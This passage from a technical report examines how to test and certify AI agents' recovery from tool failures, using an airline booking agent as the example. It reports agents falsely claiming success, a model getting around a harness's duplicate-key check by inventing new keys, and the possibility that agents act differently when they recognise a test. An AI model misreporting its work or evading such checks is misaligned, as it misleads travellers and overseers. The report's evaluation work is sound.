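Judges have similar trouble without injected faults. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 1,730 failed customer-service runs and found that agents had claimed success in 616 of them. Advani then tested whether five language models, none of them recent, could tell false successes from real ones. Given one of each, the best judge picked out the false one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges tended to treat confident closing words such as "your refund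 has been processed" as proof of success.

When each method could flag a tenth of the runs for human review, a simple program that Advani trained on word patterns caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It could help an airline decide which conversations to review, but it can't measure the failure rate by itself.

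Automatic scoring works better when the question is narrow and the scorer has the relevant facts. SSCBench's own scoring, which starts from a record of what the researchers changed, agreed with the human labels on adoption in 111 of 120 runs. Kaynar and colleagues found that two language models agreed on only 67% of runs when they had to name the kind of behaviour that led to a failure, but on 94% when they had the correct answer and only had to choose between "correct", "fabricated" and "honest failure". Agreement doesn't prove that both models are right, since they may make the same mistakes.

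Each kind of oracle would miss something different in the airline's test.

| Oracle | What it could get wrong |
|---|---|
| Final state of the booking | Passes an agent that books Tuesday but tells the traveller Wednesday |
| Final answer compared with the right answer | Passes an agent that gives the right day but charges two fees |
| List of required steps | Fails an agent that repairs the booking by another valid route |
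| Language model reading the run | Passes a false confirmation that the agent never checked |
| Person reading the run | Makes the same mistake without access to the booking records |

The airline can cover most of these gaps by combining methods. Once no earlier request can still take effect, software can check the flight and the fees in the booking records. A language model then only has to decide whether the agent claimed success, admitted failure or left the result open in its final message, and software can compare that with the records. People should check a sample from every category, including the apparent successes.

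How accurate the oracle must be depends on the failure rate the certificate allows. Suppose the agent fails to recover from 2 in 100 tool failures, and the certificate allows at most 1. If the oracle misses half of the failed recoveries, the measured rate would be 1 in 100, and the agent would appear to meet the limit. Running more tests would make the airline more confident in that rate without correcting it.

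## How do tool failures in deployment differ from injected ones?

With an accurate oracle, the airline can measure how often its agent recovers from the failures in the test. To forecast recovery in real use, it also needs to know how often its tools fail, how long each failure lasts, whether several tools fail together, and what the agent sees when a tool fails. Researchers and companies have published some evidence on each, but most of it comes from benchmarks, public tool servers and unusually bad incidents.

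### How often do tools fail?

No public dataset seems to record what share of tool calls fail for agents in commercial use. The closest substitutes are benchmarks that log every call. In *EmailBench* (2026), which tests agents on office email, four of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1,170 calls failed, or about 0.3%. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking tasks, reports errors in 0.3% of file operations, 5.2% of calls to a database of US company filings, and 11.0% of terminal commands.

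Many of these errors are probably the agent's own. The model writes the terminal commands, and the overall error rate in *BankerToolBench* ranged from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 to 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If unreliable tools were the main cause, the rates would probably be closer together. The examples in *MCPToolBench++* (2025) include missing arguments, a browser that wasn't installed, and a search service that returned an error. An airline that took its fault rate from such a log would count its agent's badly formed requests as failures of the booking service. It would also miss silent failures, because a call that returns incomplete data still counts as successful.

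Tests on live servers are closer to real use. In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks each, using 36 real tool servers that return real rate limits, mismatched data formats and brief errors. An automatic judge assigned a main cause to each of about 6,900 failed runs. Failure to recover from an error was the main cause in 10.3% of them, or about 3.6% of all runs. These figures don't show what share of tool errors the agents failed to recover from, because they don't count the errors the agents overcame. The servers were probably more stable than an airline's tools, because Bandi and colleagues fixed each server's version and restarted it between runs.

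*Gaia2* (2026) instead adds faults to a simulated environment. Some of its tasks include random tool failures, changed tool interfaces and distractions such as spam email. *ARE* (2025), which describes the software behind the test, gives a default failure probability of 0.1. That is about 30 times the rate in *EmailBench*.

### Does raising the fault rate change the result?

Testers use a high fault rate to save time. Observing 500 failures would take about 146,000 calls at the rate in *EmailBench* but only 5,000 at the rate in *Gaia2*. Using a high rate is harmless if coverage doesn't depend on the fault rate. In the radiation test, for example, the computer is in the same condition when each fault occurs as it would be in operation.

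An agent may not be in the same condition each time a tool call fails, because earlier failures stay in its context. For example, in a task with 12 calls, each of which can fail independently, a later call may fail while an earlier failure is still in the agent's context.

| Failure rate per call | Average failures per task | Share of failures that are the first in their task |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 95% |
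| 10% | 1.2 | 60% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 39% |

At a 1% failure rate, nearly every failure is the first the agent has seen during that task, but at 20%, most come after an earlier failure.

Earlier failures could make recovery worse or better. Woo and colleagues cite a study of very small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, in which a record of a failed call raised the probability of repeating that call from 0.06 to 0.54. Those numbers may not apply to the airline's agent. On the other hand, models in ToolMaze did much better when the prompt included a warning that tools might fail. An agent that has just seen two timeouts has had a similar warning, so a test with many failures could overstate how well it would catch an isolated one.

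The airline can check for this by recording how many failures preceded each injected fault in the context. If the agent recovers equally often from the first, second and third failures in comparable tasks, the high injection rate probably didn't distort the results. If it doesn't, the airline should use the recovery rate for first failures to forecast recovery from isolated faults.

Messages about some failures also stay in an agent's context long after the fault has gone. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that ran continuously for months. Its language models turned old alerts in the chat history, among other material, into false reports. A test that starts every task with an empty context can't reproduce this.

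### How long do failures last?

A failure rate alone doesn't show whether retrying will help. One tool might fail at random on one call in 100. Another might work except during a single 7.2-hour outage in a 30-day month. If calls arrive evenly, both tools fail on 1% of calls, but retrying usually succeeds with the first tool and not with the second.

Some outages last for hours. Azure (2026), Microsoft's cloud platform, reported a fault that disrupted access to GPT-5.2 in seven regions for about 20 hours in March. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists outages of about six hours at Cloudflare and Google and one of more than 24 hours at Microsoft. Such lists are little help in estimating how long failures typically last, because they leave out short ones, such as timeouts that clear in two seconds, which don't get public reports.

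Public tool servers also disappear. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested remote Model Context Protocol servers weekly for three months, starting from a list of 1,869 projects. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), 193 of 464 servers were unreachable about three days after an earlier check. Many of these were temporary deployments, and an airline's booking service should last longer, so the figures matter more for an agent that chooses its tools from a public directory.

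A tool can also keep working but change, and retrying won't help an agent that is using an interface that no longer exists. MCPEvol-Bench examined 515 server packages and found that the latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. When it simulated similar changes, GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%.

ToolMaze's agents recovered far less often from permanent explicit failures than from brief ones, so a test has to specify how long each fault in its mix lasts. A single class called "server error" would hide this difference.

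### Failures with a common cause

Suppose each call has a 1% chance of failing. If failures are independent, a call and its retry both fail once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). If every failure comes from an outage that lasts through the retry, both fail once in 100 times. At 100,000 calls a day, a single retry would leave 10 failed calls in the first case and 1,000 in the second. A second retry would reduce the failure rate to one in a million in the first case and leave it at one in 100 in the second. Even if outages cause only half of the failures, a call and its retry both fail about once in 200 times.

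In Gupta's ReliabilityBench, whether one call gets a fault doesn't depend on whether the others did, so a simple retry will seem more effective there than it would in an outage.

Real outages can also affect many tools at once. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes one on 12 November that affected 14 named services, including its email, Teams and SharePoint. A hidden defect in Windows made servers unresponsive when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft said this combination of conditions was normal and would have been harmless without the defect. An office agent that couldn't send an email might sensibly have tried Teams, which was also affected. A test that generates each tool's failures independently would rarely make both fail at once.

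Tools from different companies can also fail from a shared cause. Cloudflare carries web traffic for many other firms. When one of its components failed on 18 November 2025, a significant share of the Cloudflare-dependent services that ThousandEyes (2025) monitored returned errors within minutes. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) found that 65 of 76 reachable tool servers were on Cloudflare's network. The sample overstates the concentration because 56 of the 76 came from a single hosting platform, but at least nine of the other 20 were also on Cloudflare.

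For the airline, the most troublesome pair is the tool that changes a booking and the tool that looks it up. If the reservation system goes down just after receiving a change, the agent may also be unable to look up whether the change went through. It then can't distinguish case (a) from case (b), and the best it can do is stop and tell the traveller. Testers who break one tool at a time give the agent credit for a check that it couldn't make in a real outage. The airline should therefore include faults in which every tool that depends on the reservation system fails together.

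### When retries cause more failures

Agents can also create correlated failures themselves. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied 150 incident reports from systems that combine AI models with other components. Retry loops and deadlocks accounted for 6% of the incidents, and rate limits that spread problems from one component to others accounted for 3.3%. In one case, a tool returned a malformed reply and the software kept retrying over a weekend, which cost $2,400.

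Rate-limit failures are especially prone to growing as agents retry. Suppose a booking service accepts 1,000 calls a minute, and an airline's agents need 1,100. In the first minute the service rejects 100 calls. The agents send those again in the second minute along with 1,100 new ones, so the service receives 1,200 and rejects 200. By the tenth minute it receives 2,000 calls and rejects half of them, although travellers' demand hasn't changed. If demand then falls to 900 calls a minute, the agents need another ten minutes to clear the backlog.

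A test with one agent can't reveal problems that arise when many agents share a rate limit. The tester might inject a single "too many requests" error that clears on the next attempt, and conclude that the agent handles rate limits well. To find these problems, the tester has to run many agents at once against a simulated service that enforces a shared limit.

A slow tool can have a similar effect even without a rate limit. In eight of the ten timeout incidents that Paul and Nandy examined, one slow tool reduced the whole system's throughput by 60–80% within minutes, because other requests had to wait for it.

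### What do real failures look like to the agent?

Silent failures made up 51% of the 150 incidents in Paul and Nandy's collection. Engineers took an average of 4.2 days to detect them, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The 51% isn't the share of tool failures that are silent, because only 29 of the incidents began with tools and the collection includes only incidents that affected users or alerted an engineer. A timeout that an agent handled correctly would rarely appear in it. The collection also excludes outages at outside providers unless the system's own design made them worse.

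Wu looks more closely at silent failures in a single system. Over eight weeks, 22 of them went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and people reading the assistant's output found about 70%. In one case, a logging bug saved an error page in a store of material for the language model, which then wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. The error reached the model as ordinary text, with nothing to mark it as a failed call. A test that injects only timeouts and error codes would miss this kind of failure. Wu selected only silent failures, so the study can't show how common they are relative to explicit ones.

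Even an explicit failure can be misleading. During the March outage, Azure's customers received error codes 400, which normally means that the request is malformed, and 429, which normally means that the customer has sent too many requests. An agent that believed these codes would rewrite a correct request or slow down, but neither would fix the fault, which was in the platform. A tester who assumes that every platform outage produces a "service unavailable" message would miss this case.

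Catalogues of incidents can suggest other faults to inject. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 publicly disclosed events, including 92 safety failures that involved no attacker. Failure rates can't be calculated from these catalogues, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident over the same period. Companies could fill this gap by publishing how often each tool was called and the number, length and type of its failures.

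### Reweighting the results to match real use

If the airline knows its own mix of failures, it can correct a test that used a different mix by putting its own weights into C = Σ wᵢCᵢ. Suppose the agent recovers from 98% of timeouts, 95% of rate limits and 35% of stale tool results.

| Mix of failures | Timeouts | Rate limits | Stale data | Overall recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers in the test | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 76% |
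| Field mix A | 70% | 25% | 5% | 94.1% |
| Field mix B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 72.2% |

The agent is the same in every row, but the 76% test result is 18 points too low for an airline with mix A and about four points too high for one with mix B.

The weights should be estimated as carefully as the recovery rates. Suppose the airline's logs contain 700 timeouts, 250 rate limits and 50 cases of stale data, which gives mix A. The software records every timeout and rate limit, but staff discover stale data only when a traveller complains. If they discover one case in ten, the true number is 500. Stale data then makes up about 34% of the failures, and overall recovery is about 76%, not 94.1%. To avoid this undercount, the airline should check a random sample of apparently successful replies against its booking records.

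A fault injection test may also need to weight fault types separately for each tool, because an average across all tools can hide how differently they fail. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a missing file or folder caused 59.5% of failed file operations, while every failure of the tools for messages and stored state was an error in the running tool.

No weight can correct for a type of failure that the testers never injected, which is again the problem of assumption coverage. Suppose false confirmations make up 10% of the airline's tool failures, and the other 90% follow mix A. The three tested types contribute 0.90 × 94.1% = 84.7% to overall recovery. The untested type could add from 0 to 10 points, so the total lies between 84.7% and 94.7%. Leaving false confirmations out of the formula gives 94.1% again, which amounts to assuming that the agent recovers from them as often as from the rest.

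### Could the agent recognise the test?

Reweighting also assumes that the agent responds to an injected failure as it would to a real one. But the agent might detect signs of a test, such as artificial file names or tools that fail far more often than a working business would tolerate. It might then check its results more carefully than usual, or retry a payment freely because no real money seemed to be at stake.

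The effect of ToolMaze's warning shows that expecting faults can change a recovery rate considerably. But the warning was in the prompt, so the result doesn't show whether models infer from other clues that faults are likely, or whether they act differently when they do.

A tester could measure whether a model recognizes a test by running the same task and fault in pairs, once with realistic names, dates and web addresses and once with obvious signs of a test. A difference in recovery would suggest that the signs matter. Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested gives weaker evidence, because the question may create the suspicion, and a model might respond to clues without mentioning them.

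### Testing in the live service

Chaos engineering avoids some of these problems by injecting faults into a service while customers use it. Gupta traces the practice to Netflix's "Simian Army", a set of programs that caused failures in the company's own systems. If the airline did this, the travellers, bookings, harness and load would all be real, and the model would have fewer clues that it was being tested. But the testers would still choose the faults, so they would have to reweight the results.

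Injecting faults into live bookings would also harm real travellers. If the airline handles 20,000 bookings a day and injects a fault into one in 1,000, it will inject 600 in a month. An agent that recovers from 94% of them would leave 36 travellers with a problem the airline caused on purpose. An injected delay could also slow the whole system, as in the timeout incidents above. It would be sensible to start with faults that are easy to undo, such as timeouts on fare lookups, and to stop automatically if errors rise elsewhere. The airline shouldn't send false confirmations to people who are about to travel, so these tests would leave out silent failures, which are the hardest to study in any other way.

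Deliberate faults can also show whether the monitoring works. Wu discovered that 67 automatic checks had been running for months without checking anything, and now breaks parts of the system on purpose to confirm that each check raises an alarm. An airline that takes its weights from monitoring data has good reason to test its monitoring the same way.

Shadow monitoring is safer. It gives a second copy of the agent the same requests and tool replies as the live one but blocks the copy's actions. The airline can then see how a new version would respond to a real failure without exposing travellers to its mistakes. As in replay, though, no recorded reply exists once the copy chooses a different call from the live agent. Letting the copy make its own lookups solves part of the problem but adds traffic, which could push the live agent over a rate limit.

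For common failures, a large airline can study its live agent. With 12 calls per booking and the failure rate from *EmailBench*, 20,000 bookings a day would produce about 800 explicit failures. Staff could sample 200 from many different weeks, so that a single outage doesn't dominate, and check each against the booking records. If the test predicts 94.1% recovery from explicit failures, they should find about 12 that the agent didn't handle. Finding 40 would mean that the weights were wrong, the test missed a type of failure, or the agent behaves differently in real use. To check a forecast for silent failures, staff would also have to sample calls that appeared to succeed.

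## Can recovery be certified in the software around the model?

Many of the difficulties so far come from the model, which may respond to the same timeout in different ways. The harness is ordinary software, which engineers have designed to recover from lost messages for decades. If the harness can handle a tool failure before the model has to, the airline might be able to certify that part of recovery by the older methods.

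### Recovering from a lost reply

In case (b), the booking service moves the traveller to Tuesday and charges the fee, but its reply never arrives. The simplest remedy is to retry a limited number of times. The harness sends the request again after the timeout, waits longer before each new attempt, and gives up after, say, three attempts. This works in case (a) but charges a second fee in case (b).

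An idempotency key prevents the second fee. The key is a label, such as "change-5512", that the harness attaches to the first request and to every repeat. The service stores the key with the result, and if it receives the key again, it returns the stored result and changes nothing. According to Liu and colleagues, the first request must already carry the key, since adding one later can't protect a request that went out without it. The repeat must have the same key and details, and must arrive before the service discards the key, which happens after 24 hours in their test.

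If the harness crashes while waiting for the reply, it loses the request and the key from memory. To keep a record of them, the harness writes an entry to a log on disk, also called a ledger, before it sends the request. The entry contains the intended change, the key and the status "in flight", which the harness changes to "completed" when the reply arrives. After a crash, any entry still marked "in flight" represents a request whose outcome is unknown.

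Reconciliation then finds out what happened. The harness queries the booking service about change-5512, with three possible results:

- The change went through. The harness marks the entry as completed and gives the model the confirmation.
- The request ended without changing anything and can't take effect later. The harness sends it again with the same key.
- The service can't tell. The harness leaves the entry open and, after a time limit, passes it to a member of staff.

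Leaving the entry open is better than guessing, because a wrong guess could lead to a second fee or a missing seat. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) add in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that a refund issued on a guess may cover a fee the airline never charged. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents. The system similarly blocks automatic repeats of an action with an unknown outcome until reconciliation has produced enough evidence.

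### Why fault injection suits this software

Engineers developed fault injection for mechanisms much like these. The Delta-4 controllers and protocols also had a definite trigger, a limited set of states, and a correct response that engineers could specify in advance. A tester can crash the harness between any two steps, which gives perhaps half a dozen crash points for each kind of action. The wording of an error message does not affect a ledger, and the same fault at the same point should produce the same result every time.

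Xu tested a harness that combines keys, a ledger and reconciliation. The test covered ten classes of fault, including crashes before and after the action, lost and delayed replies, requests delivered twice, and failed writes to disk. A separate database recorded what the target had done, so the test didn't depend on the harness's records.

Before the fault trials, Xu collected 96 responses from two language models to 24 invented cases. Xu then fed these same responses to every version of the harness, so neither model took part in the trials. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, and the main results below were the same on both.

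| Version of the harness | Repeated actions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0 of 200 | 300 of 300 runs |
| Each of three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | No recovery procedure |
| Full version without the ledger | 0 of 300 | 200 of 300 runs |
| Full version without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | Outcome unknown after all 100 crashes that followed an action |

The figure of 117 depends on the mix of actions. In a later set of trials with lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. Those 66 were all the trials that added an alert or updated a ticket. The other 34 changed the status of a case. The target allowed this only if the case still had its old status, so it rejected the second request. An airline could protect bookings the same way, by accepting a move to Tuesday only if the booking is still for Monday.

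Suppose a service acts on each key at most once and returns the original result for repeats. Li proved that resending a request with the same key until an answer arrives then completes the action exactly once, whatever happened to the first request. Xu's conclusion that idempotency is not recovery is consistent with this proof, because Xu's harness reports an unfinished action as ambiguous and doesn't resend it, so only reconciliation could settle the outcome. A harness therefore needs some way to finish an interrupted action, and resending with the same key is enough if the service meets Li's conditions. Both resending and reconciliation need a ledger, because the key has to survive the crash. Reconciliation becomes essential when the key has expired or the service doesn't return the original result.

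The protection slows the harness down. The full version handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, 3 against 21 on Windows and 42 against 319 on Linux. This would matter for a payment network but probably not for the airline, since even three actions a second comes to about 260,000 a day. A more serious problem arose when the harness couldn't save its evidence of an action. It did not mark the action as complete, and 75 of 100 such trials ended unresolved. An airline would have to decide whether it prefers unresolved actions to an occasional false record.

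These results concern only the software, because no model saw an unresolved action and decided what to do next. They are also narrower than one might expect from 7,513 trials, because the 96 responses contained only 42 different proposed actions, and repeating an action in software that behaves consistently adds little. Xu also built the simpler versions and the target, so the comparison shows what the mechanisms do but doesn't show that this harness is better than commercial ones.

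### What the tool has to offer

The harness can't supply all of this alone, because a key is useless if the booking service ignores it. Li tested how much depends on the model, the harness and the tool's contract, meaning what the tool promises about repeated requests and lookups. The experiment covered 25,930 runs with nine recent models and six simulated services. Li counted any repeated action as a duplicate, even if the agent later undid it.

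When the agent could look up whether its action had gone through, the choice of model mattered most. Six leading models checked before retrying, so they duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs with a lost reply, compared with 18% for two weaker models. Every task told the agent to do each thing exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six of the models, duplicates after faults of this kind rose from 12% to 22%.

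Good models helped little with faults that a lookup couldn't resolve. The same six leading models duplicated the action in 56% of runs in which the first request was still on its way, and in 74% of runs in which the network delivered one request twice. The second fault produces no error, so the agent has no reason to check. For these faults, the contract accounted for 81% of the variation that Li's statistical analysis explained, and the model for 8%.

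Li then let every action that needed a key accept one. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The alternative is to wait until no earlier request can still arrive. Waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs when requests were at most 90 seconds late. When some were up to two hours late, waiting as long as an hour succeeded in 84% of runs, and the average task took 50 simulated minutes. When the harness attached keys automatically, 94% of runs succeeded, and they took a minute and a half.

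Many tools' descriptions don't mention any such help. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools on public Model Context Protocol servers. The standard has a field for stating that a repeated call is harmless, but none for naming a key, a way to check a request's status, or a way to undo it. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every field. Among the rest, 47% had no such information. Some tools may accept keys even though these fields don't show it, so the census doesn't establish how many are unsafe to repeat. A harness can't find this out from the standard fields either, so someone at the airline would have to check each tool.

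Handling each call perfectly can still produce a bad overall result. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a €1,500 budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the agent over budget. It cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight. To prevent this, the airline and the hotel would have to hold their bookings until both were ready to confirm, and no harness can arrange that without their help.

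### Retry handlers in current frameworks

Developers often build a harness from a framework, a ready-made set of components, and the popular frameworks include ways to handle failed calls. LangChain has a component that retries a failed tool call up to twice by default, with a longer wait before the second retry. If the call still fails, it passes the error to the model. The component retries any error it can't classify, which may well include a timeout from a booking tool. Google's *Reflect and retry* describes a plugin that gives the model guidance about the failure and lets it try again, up to a limit. According to Woo and colleagues, OpenAI's framework turns the error into a message for the model, and Claude Code lets developers add their own text after a failed call. Their survey in October 2026 found no controlled evaluation of any of these handlers.

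None of this protects the traveller from a second fee. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 major frameworks and found none that ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once. Automatic retries can even do harm. When Li added a typical retry component that repeated timed-out calls before the model saw the error, the share of runs with each action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Retries did fix timeouts in AgentCheck, but Li points out that tests of that kind don't track whether the failed request took effect. It is sensible to retry lookups freely but to retry changes only with an idempotency key. LangChain's retry component allows this because developers can list the tools it applies to.

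The choice of product mattered much less. With the same model, three commercial or open harnesses and a minimal one each produced duplicates in 26% to 30% of runs. Li's conclusion that the harness barely matters holds only for these four, which shared a preamble and, as far as possible, the same tools. The retry experiment shows that adding one component can greatly change the result.

Some frameworks can also save each model call and tool call as a separate step, as Temporal's *Google ADK integration* describes. After a crash, the program can continue from the saved steps without asking the model again, so the model can't write a slightly different request. But if the crash comes after the airline changes the booking and before the software saves the result, the record can't show whether the change went through, so the harness still needs a key or a lookup for that call.

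### When the model writes a new request

Deduplication depends on recognising that two requests have the same purpose. This is easy when the harness resends a request itself, but much harder when the model responds to a timeout by writing a new call, because the harness must then determine whether that call is a repeat or a separate action.

One option is to let the model supply the key. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* tried this in 17 interrupted tasks with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. After the interruption, the model took harmful actions in six tasks without keys, five with keys, and seven when the harness also blocked every change that lacked a key. The model tended to invent a new key for the same operation. In three cases the harness detected a conflict over a repeated key, and the model got around it by using a new key.

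Stronger models do better. In Li's experiment, there were 490 cases where agents had keys available and repeated a request that was still on its way. They reused the original key in 432 cases, none of which produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the first request had no key, and 68% of these led to a duplicate. In the other two, the agent changed the key, for example by adding "retry1" to it, and both led to a duplicate. This failure rate is low, but it depends on the model and could change with a new version or, as with GPT-5.6 Luna, with the label on a second key.

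The harness could instead derive the key from the request's content, so that identical requests always get the same key. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* checked this idea against 30 recorded recoveries that had done harm. In 14 to 18 of them, depending on how strictly it compared requests, the harness would have recognised every harmful action as a repeat. But in 30 recorded tasks, most of them harmless, it would also have matched actions that the task required. For example, a traveller might move from a Monday flight to a Tuesday one, change back to Monday, and then decide on Tuesday after all. The third request is identical to the first, so the harness would return the old confirmation and leave the traveller on the Monday flight, which is the silent failure the airline wants to avoid.

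A better design gives each decision an identifier when the traveller confirms it, and attaches that identifier to every call that carries out the decision. The harness then doesn't have to infer the purpose from the call. This suits a booking form with a "confirm" button, but is harder with an agent that plans its own steps, because the model alone decides what counts as one action.

### Failures the harness can't see

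A false confirmation gets past all four mechanisms. The reply arrives on time, the harness marks the entry as completed, and no retry or reconciliation begins. None of Xu's ten fault classes includes a plausible but false reply from the target, so the test couldn't have revealed this weakness.

The harness could look up the booking after every apparent success, which would supply the evidence that some agents in SSCBench never sought. The benefit depends on what the lookup checks, and *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists the quality of such checks as a limitation of its method. Checking only that the booking now shows Tuesday would miss a second fee. A check can also use stale data. In Li's tests, agents duplicated fewer actions when a tool offered no lookup (13%) than when they could read its records (about 30%), because without a lookup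 they usually asked a human operator.

The harness also cannot detect a mistaken first request. Content-based keys would not have fully prevented the harm in any of the six recorded recoveries where the agent made a new, incorrect change, because that change did not repeat an earlier request.

### One certificate or two?

The airline could try to certify the two layers separately. A certificate for the harness might read: "Each confirmed decision changes the booking at most once, and within 24 hours the harness records it as done, records it as not done, or passes it to staff." This would hold if every request carries the decision's identifier and the booking service acts only once on each identifier and answers status queries correctly. The certificate doesn't mention the model, so the airline wouldn't have to repeat the tests whenever the provider released a new one. Testing the harness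 also takes little compute, because no model has to run. The airline would then test the model only on tasks the harness doesn't handle, such as noticing a wrong fare and telling the traveller the truth.

The objection is that the layers affect each other. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, argues that testers should examine the whole chain from agent to tool, because a silent failure is a property of the interaction and can't be assigned to one part.

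In Li's experiment, for example, one protective component worked as designed, but the system did worse when a request was delayed. The component told the model that the harness would check before repeating any request, and GPT-6 Sol relied on that check. When a request was still on its way, the model asked a human in 3% of runs, down from 12%. Duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the harness's check couldn't detect the delayed request either.

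A message from the harness can also make a model give up. In AgentFaultBench, Gupta kept the protection against duplicates the same and changed only the advice the model received. With the advice, GPT-4o mini failed 20 tasks that it completed with a neutral reminder. All 20 involved rate limits that would soon have cleared. After receiving the advice, the agent called none of its tools, although they were still available. The advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked, but Gupta couldn't establish that this instruction caused the failures.

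The layers also interact because the harness determines which failures reach the model. Suppose the harness resolves 90% of tool failures, and the model recovers from 95% of failures when tested without the harness. Combining the two figures predicts 99.5% recovery. But the harness has resolved the easy failures, so the model sees only the hard ones. If it recovers from half of those, overall recovery is 95%, with ten times as many unrecovered failures as predicted. Popov and Strigini's warning about checkers applies here too, because the harness's 90% would change if a new model sent different requests.

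The objection rules out multiplying two recovery rates, but it leaves room for some separate claims. "At most one change per decision" is supposed to hold for any request the model might send, so it doesn't depend on how often the model sends each kind. To support it, testers should go beyond recorded responses, send the harness malformed, repeated, reworded and out-of-order requests, and crash it at every step. The harness must also attach the identifiers itself, where the model can't change them. Tests can't cover every request, but the harness has few enough states that engineers could add a formal proof of the design. They would need both the tests and the proof, since fault injection found a defect in a Delta-4 protocol whose specification other engineers had already verified.

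Although the airline can certify a property of the harness without the model, it has to test the model with the harness in place, because the model's recovery rate depends on how the harness delivers each error.

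## How much evidence would a certificate need?

The airline can prove some properties of its harness, but it can only learn how often the model recovers by counting runs. The number of runs it needs depends mainly on the failure rate it wants to claim.

### Counting clean runs

Suppose the agent recovers in every one of n test runs. It may never fail, or it may fail occasionally and have been lucky. If its true failure probability is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

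p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. The formula also gives the number of clean runs that a claim needs.

| Claimed recovery rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.5% | 598 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

A certificate that the agent fails to recover from at most 1 in 100 tool failures therefore needs 299 clean runs. The test can allow one failed recovery if it has 473 runs, two if it has 628, or three if it has 773. But the tester has to choose the length and the permitted number of failed recoveries in advance. An agent that fails to recover 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test. If the tester starts again after each failed attempt, that agent has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

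An agent is also likely to pass only if its failure rate is well below the bound. An agent that fails in 0.5% of runs has a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure, and one that fails in 0.1% of runs has a 74% chance.

Most published tests are too small to support strict claims. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests that try to make models produce harmful output. A model that produces harmful output for one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of producing none in a 313-prompt test. A perfect score on the paper's largest test, which has 2,100 prompts, supports an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate. A perfect score on AgentCheck's 120 scenarios would support a weaker bound of about 2.5%.

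These figures apply to one mix of failures. If the airline doesn't trust its estimate of the mix, it can require the same bound for each kind of tool failure. An agent that fails on less than 1% of each kind also fails on less than 1% of any mix. With four kinds, the airline would need 437 clean runs of each, or 1,748 in total, to be 95% confident in all four bounds at once.

### Repeats of the same scenario

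The rule of three assumes independent runs, and repeats of one scenario aren't independent. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent runs a set of repeats is worth:

effective runs = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of scenarios, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. ρ is 0 if one run's result doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two always agree.

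Suppose the airline runs 120 scenarios ten times each and ρ is 0.5. The 1,200 runs give about as much information as 218 independent runs. If the agent never fails, they support an upper bound of about 1.4% on its failure rate, rather than the 0.25% that 1,200 independent runs would support. Running each scenario 100 times would raise the effective number of runs only to about 238, and further repetition could never raise it above 240. The airline would learn more from running 598 different scenarios once each.

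The formula describes the precision of an average, so it gives only a rough answer for a clean record. The airline also can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because every run has the same result. It would have to take ρ from an earlier test in which the agent sometimes failed, or assume the worst case of 1 and count scenarios rather than runs.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) shows how easily a test can count cases that aren't independent. In its system, language models turn written requirements into a formal design and correct it until a checker finds no errors. All 604 test cases eventually passed, and from this the paper derives a 95% upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate, which it limits to similar prompts and the four models it tested. But the 604 cases appear to be 151 prompts, each given to all four models. If so,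 they are not fully independent, and in the worst case the bound would be about 2%.

Different scenarios can also be related. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that requests may share an incident, a stored copy of some data, or a route through the provider's servers. A hundred booking changes generated from one template may contain little more information than a few. The airline should therefore record which runs share a template, a tool or a test session, so its analysis can group them.

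### What the bound leaves out

The 95% accounts only for chance in which test cases were drawn. As Zhao notes, collecting more observations doesn't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, a biased judge or a wrong assumption of independence.

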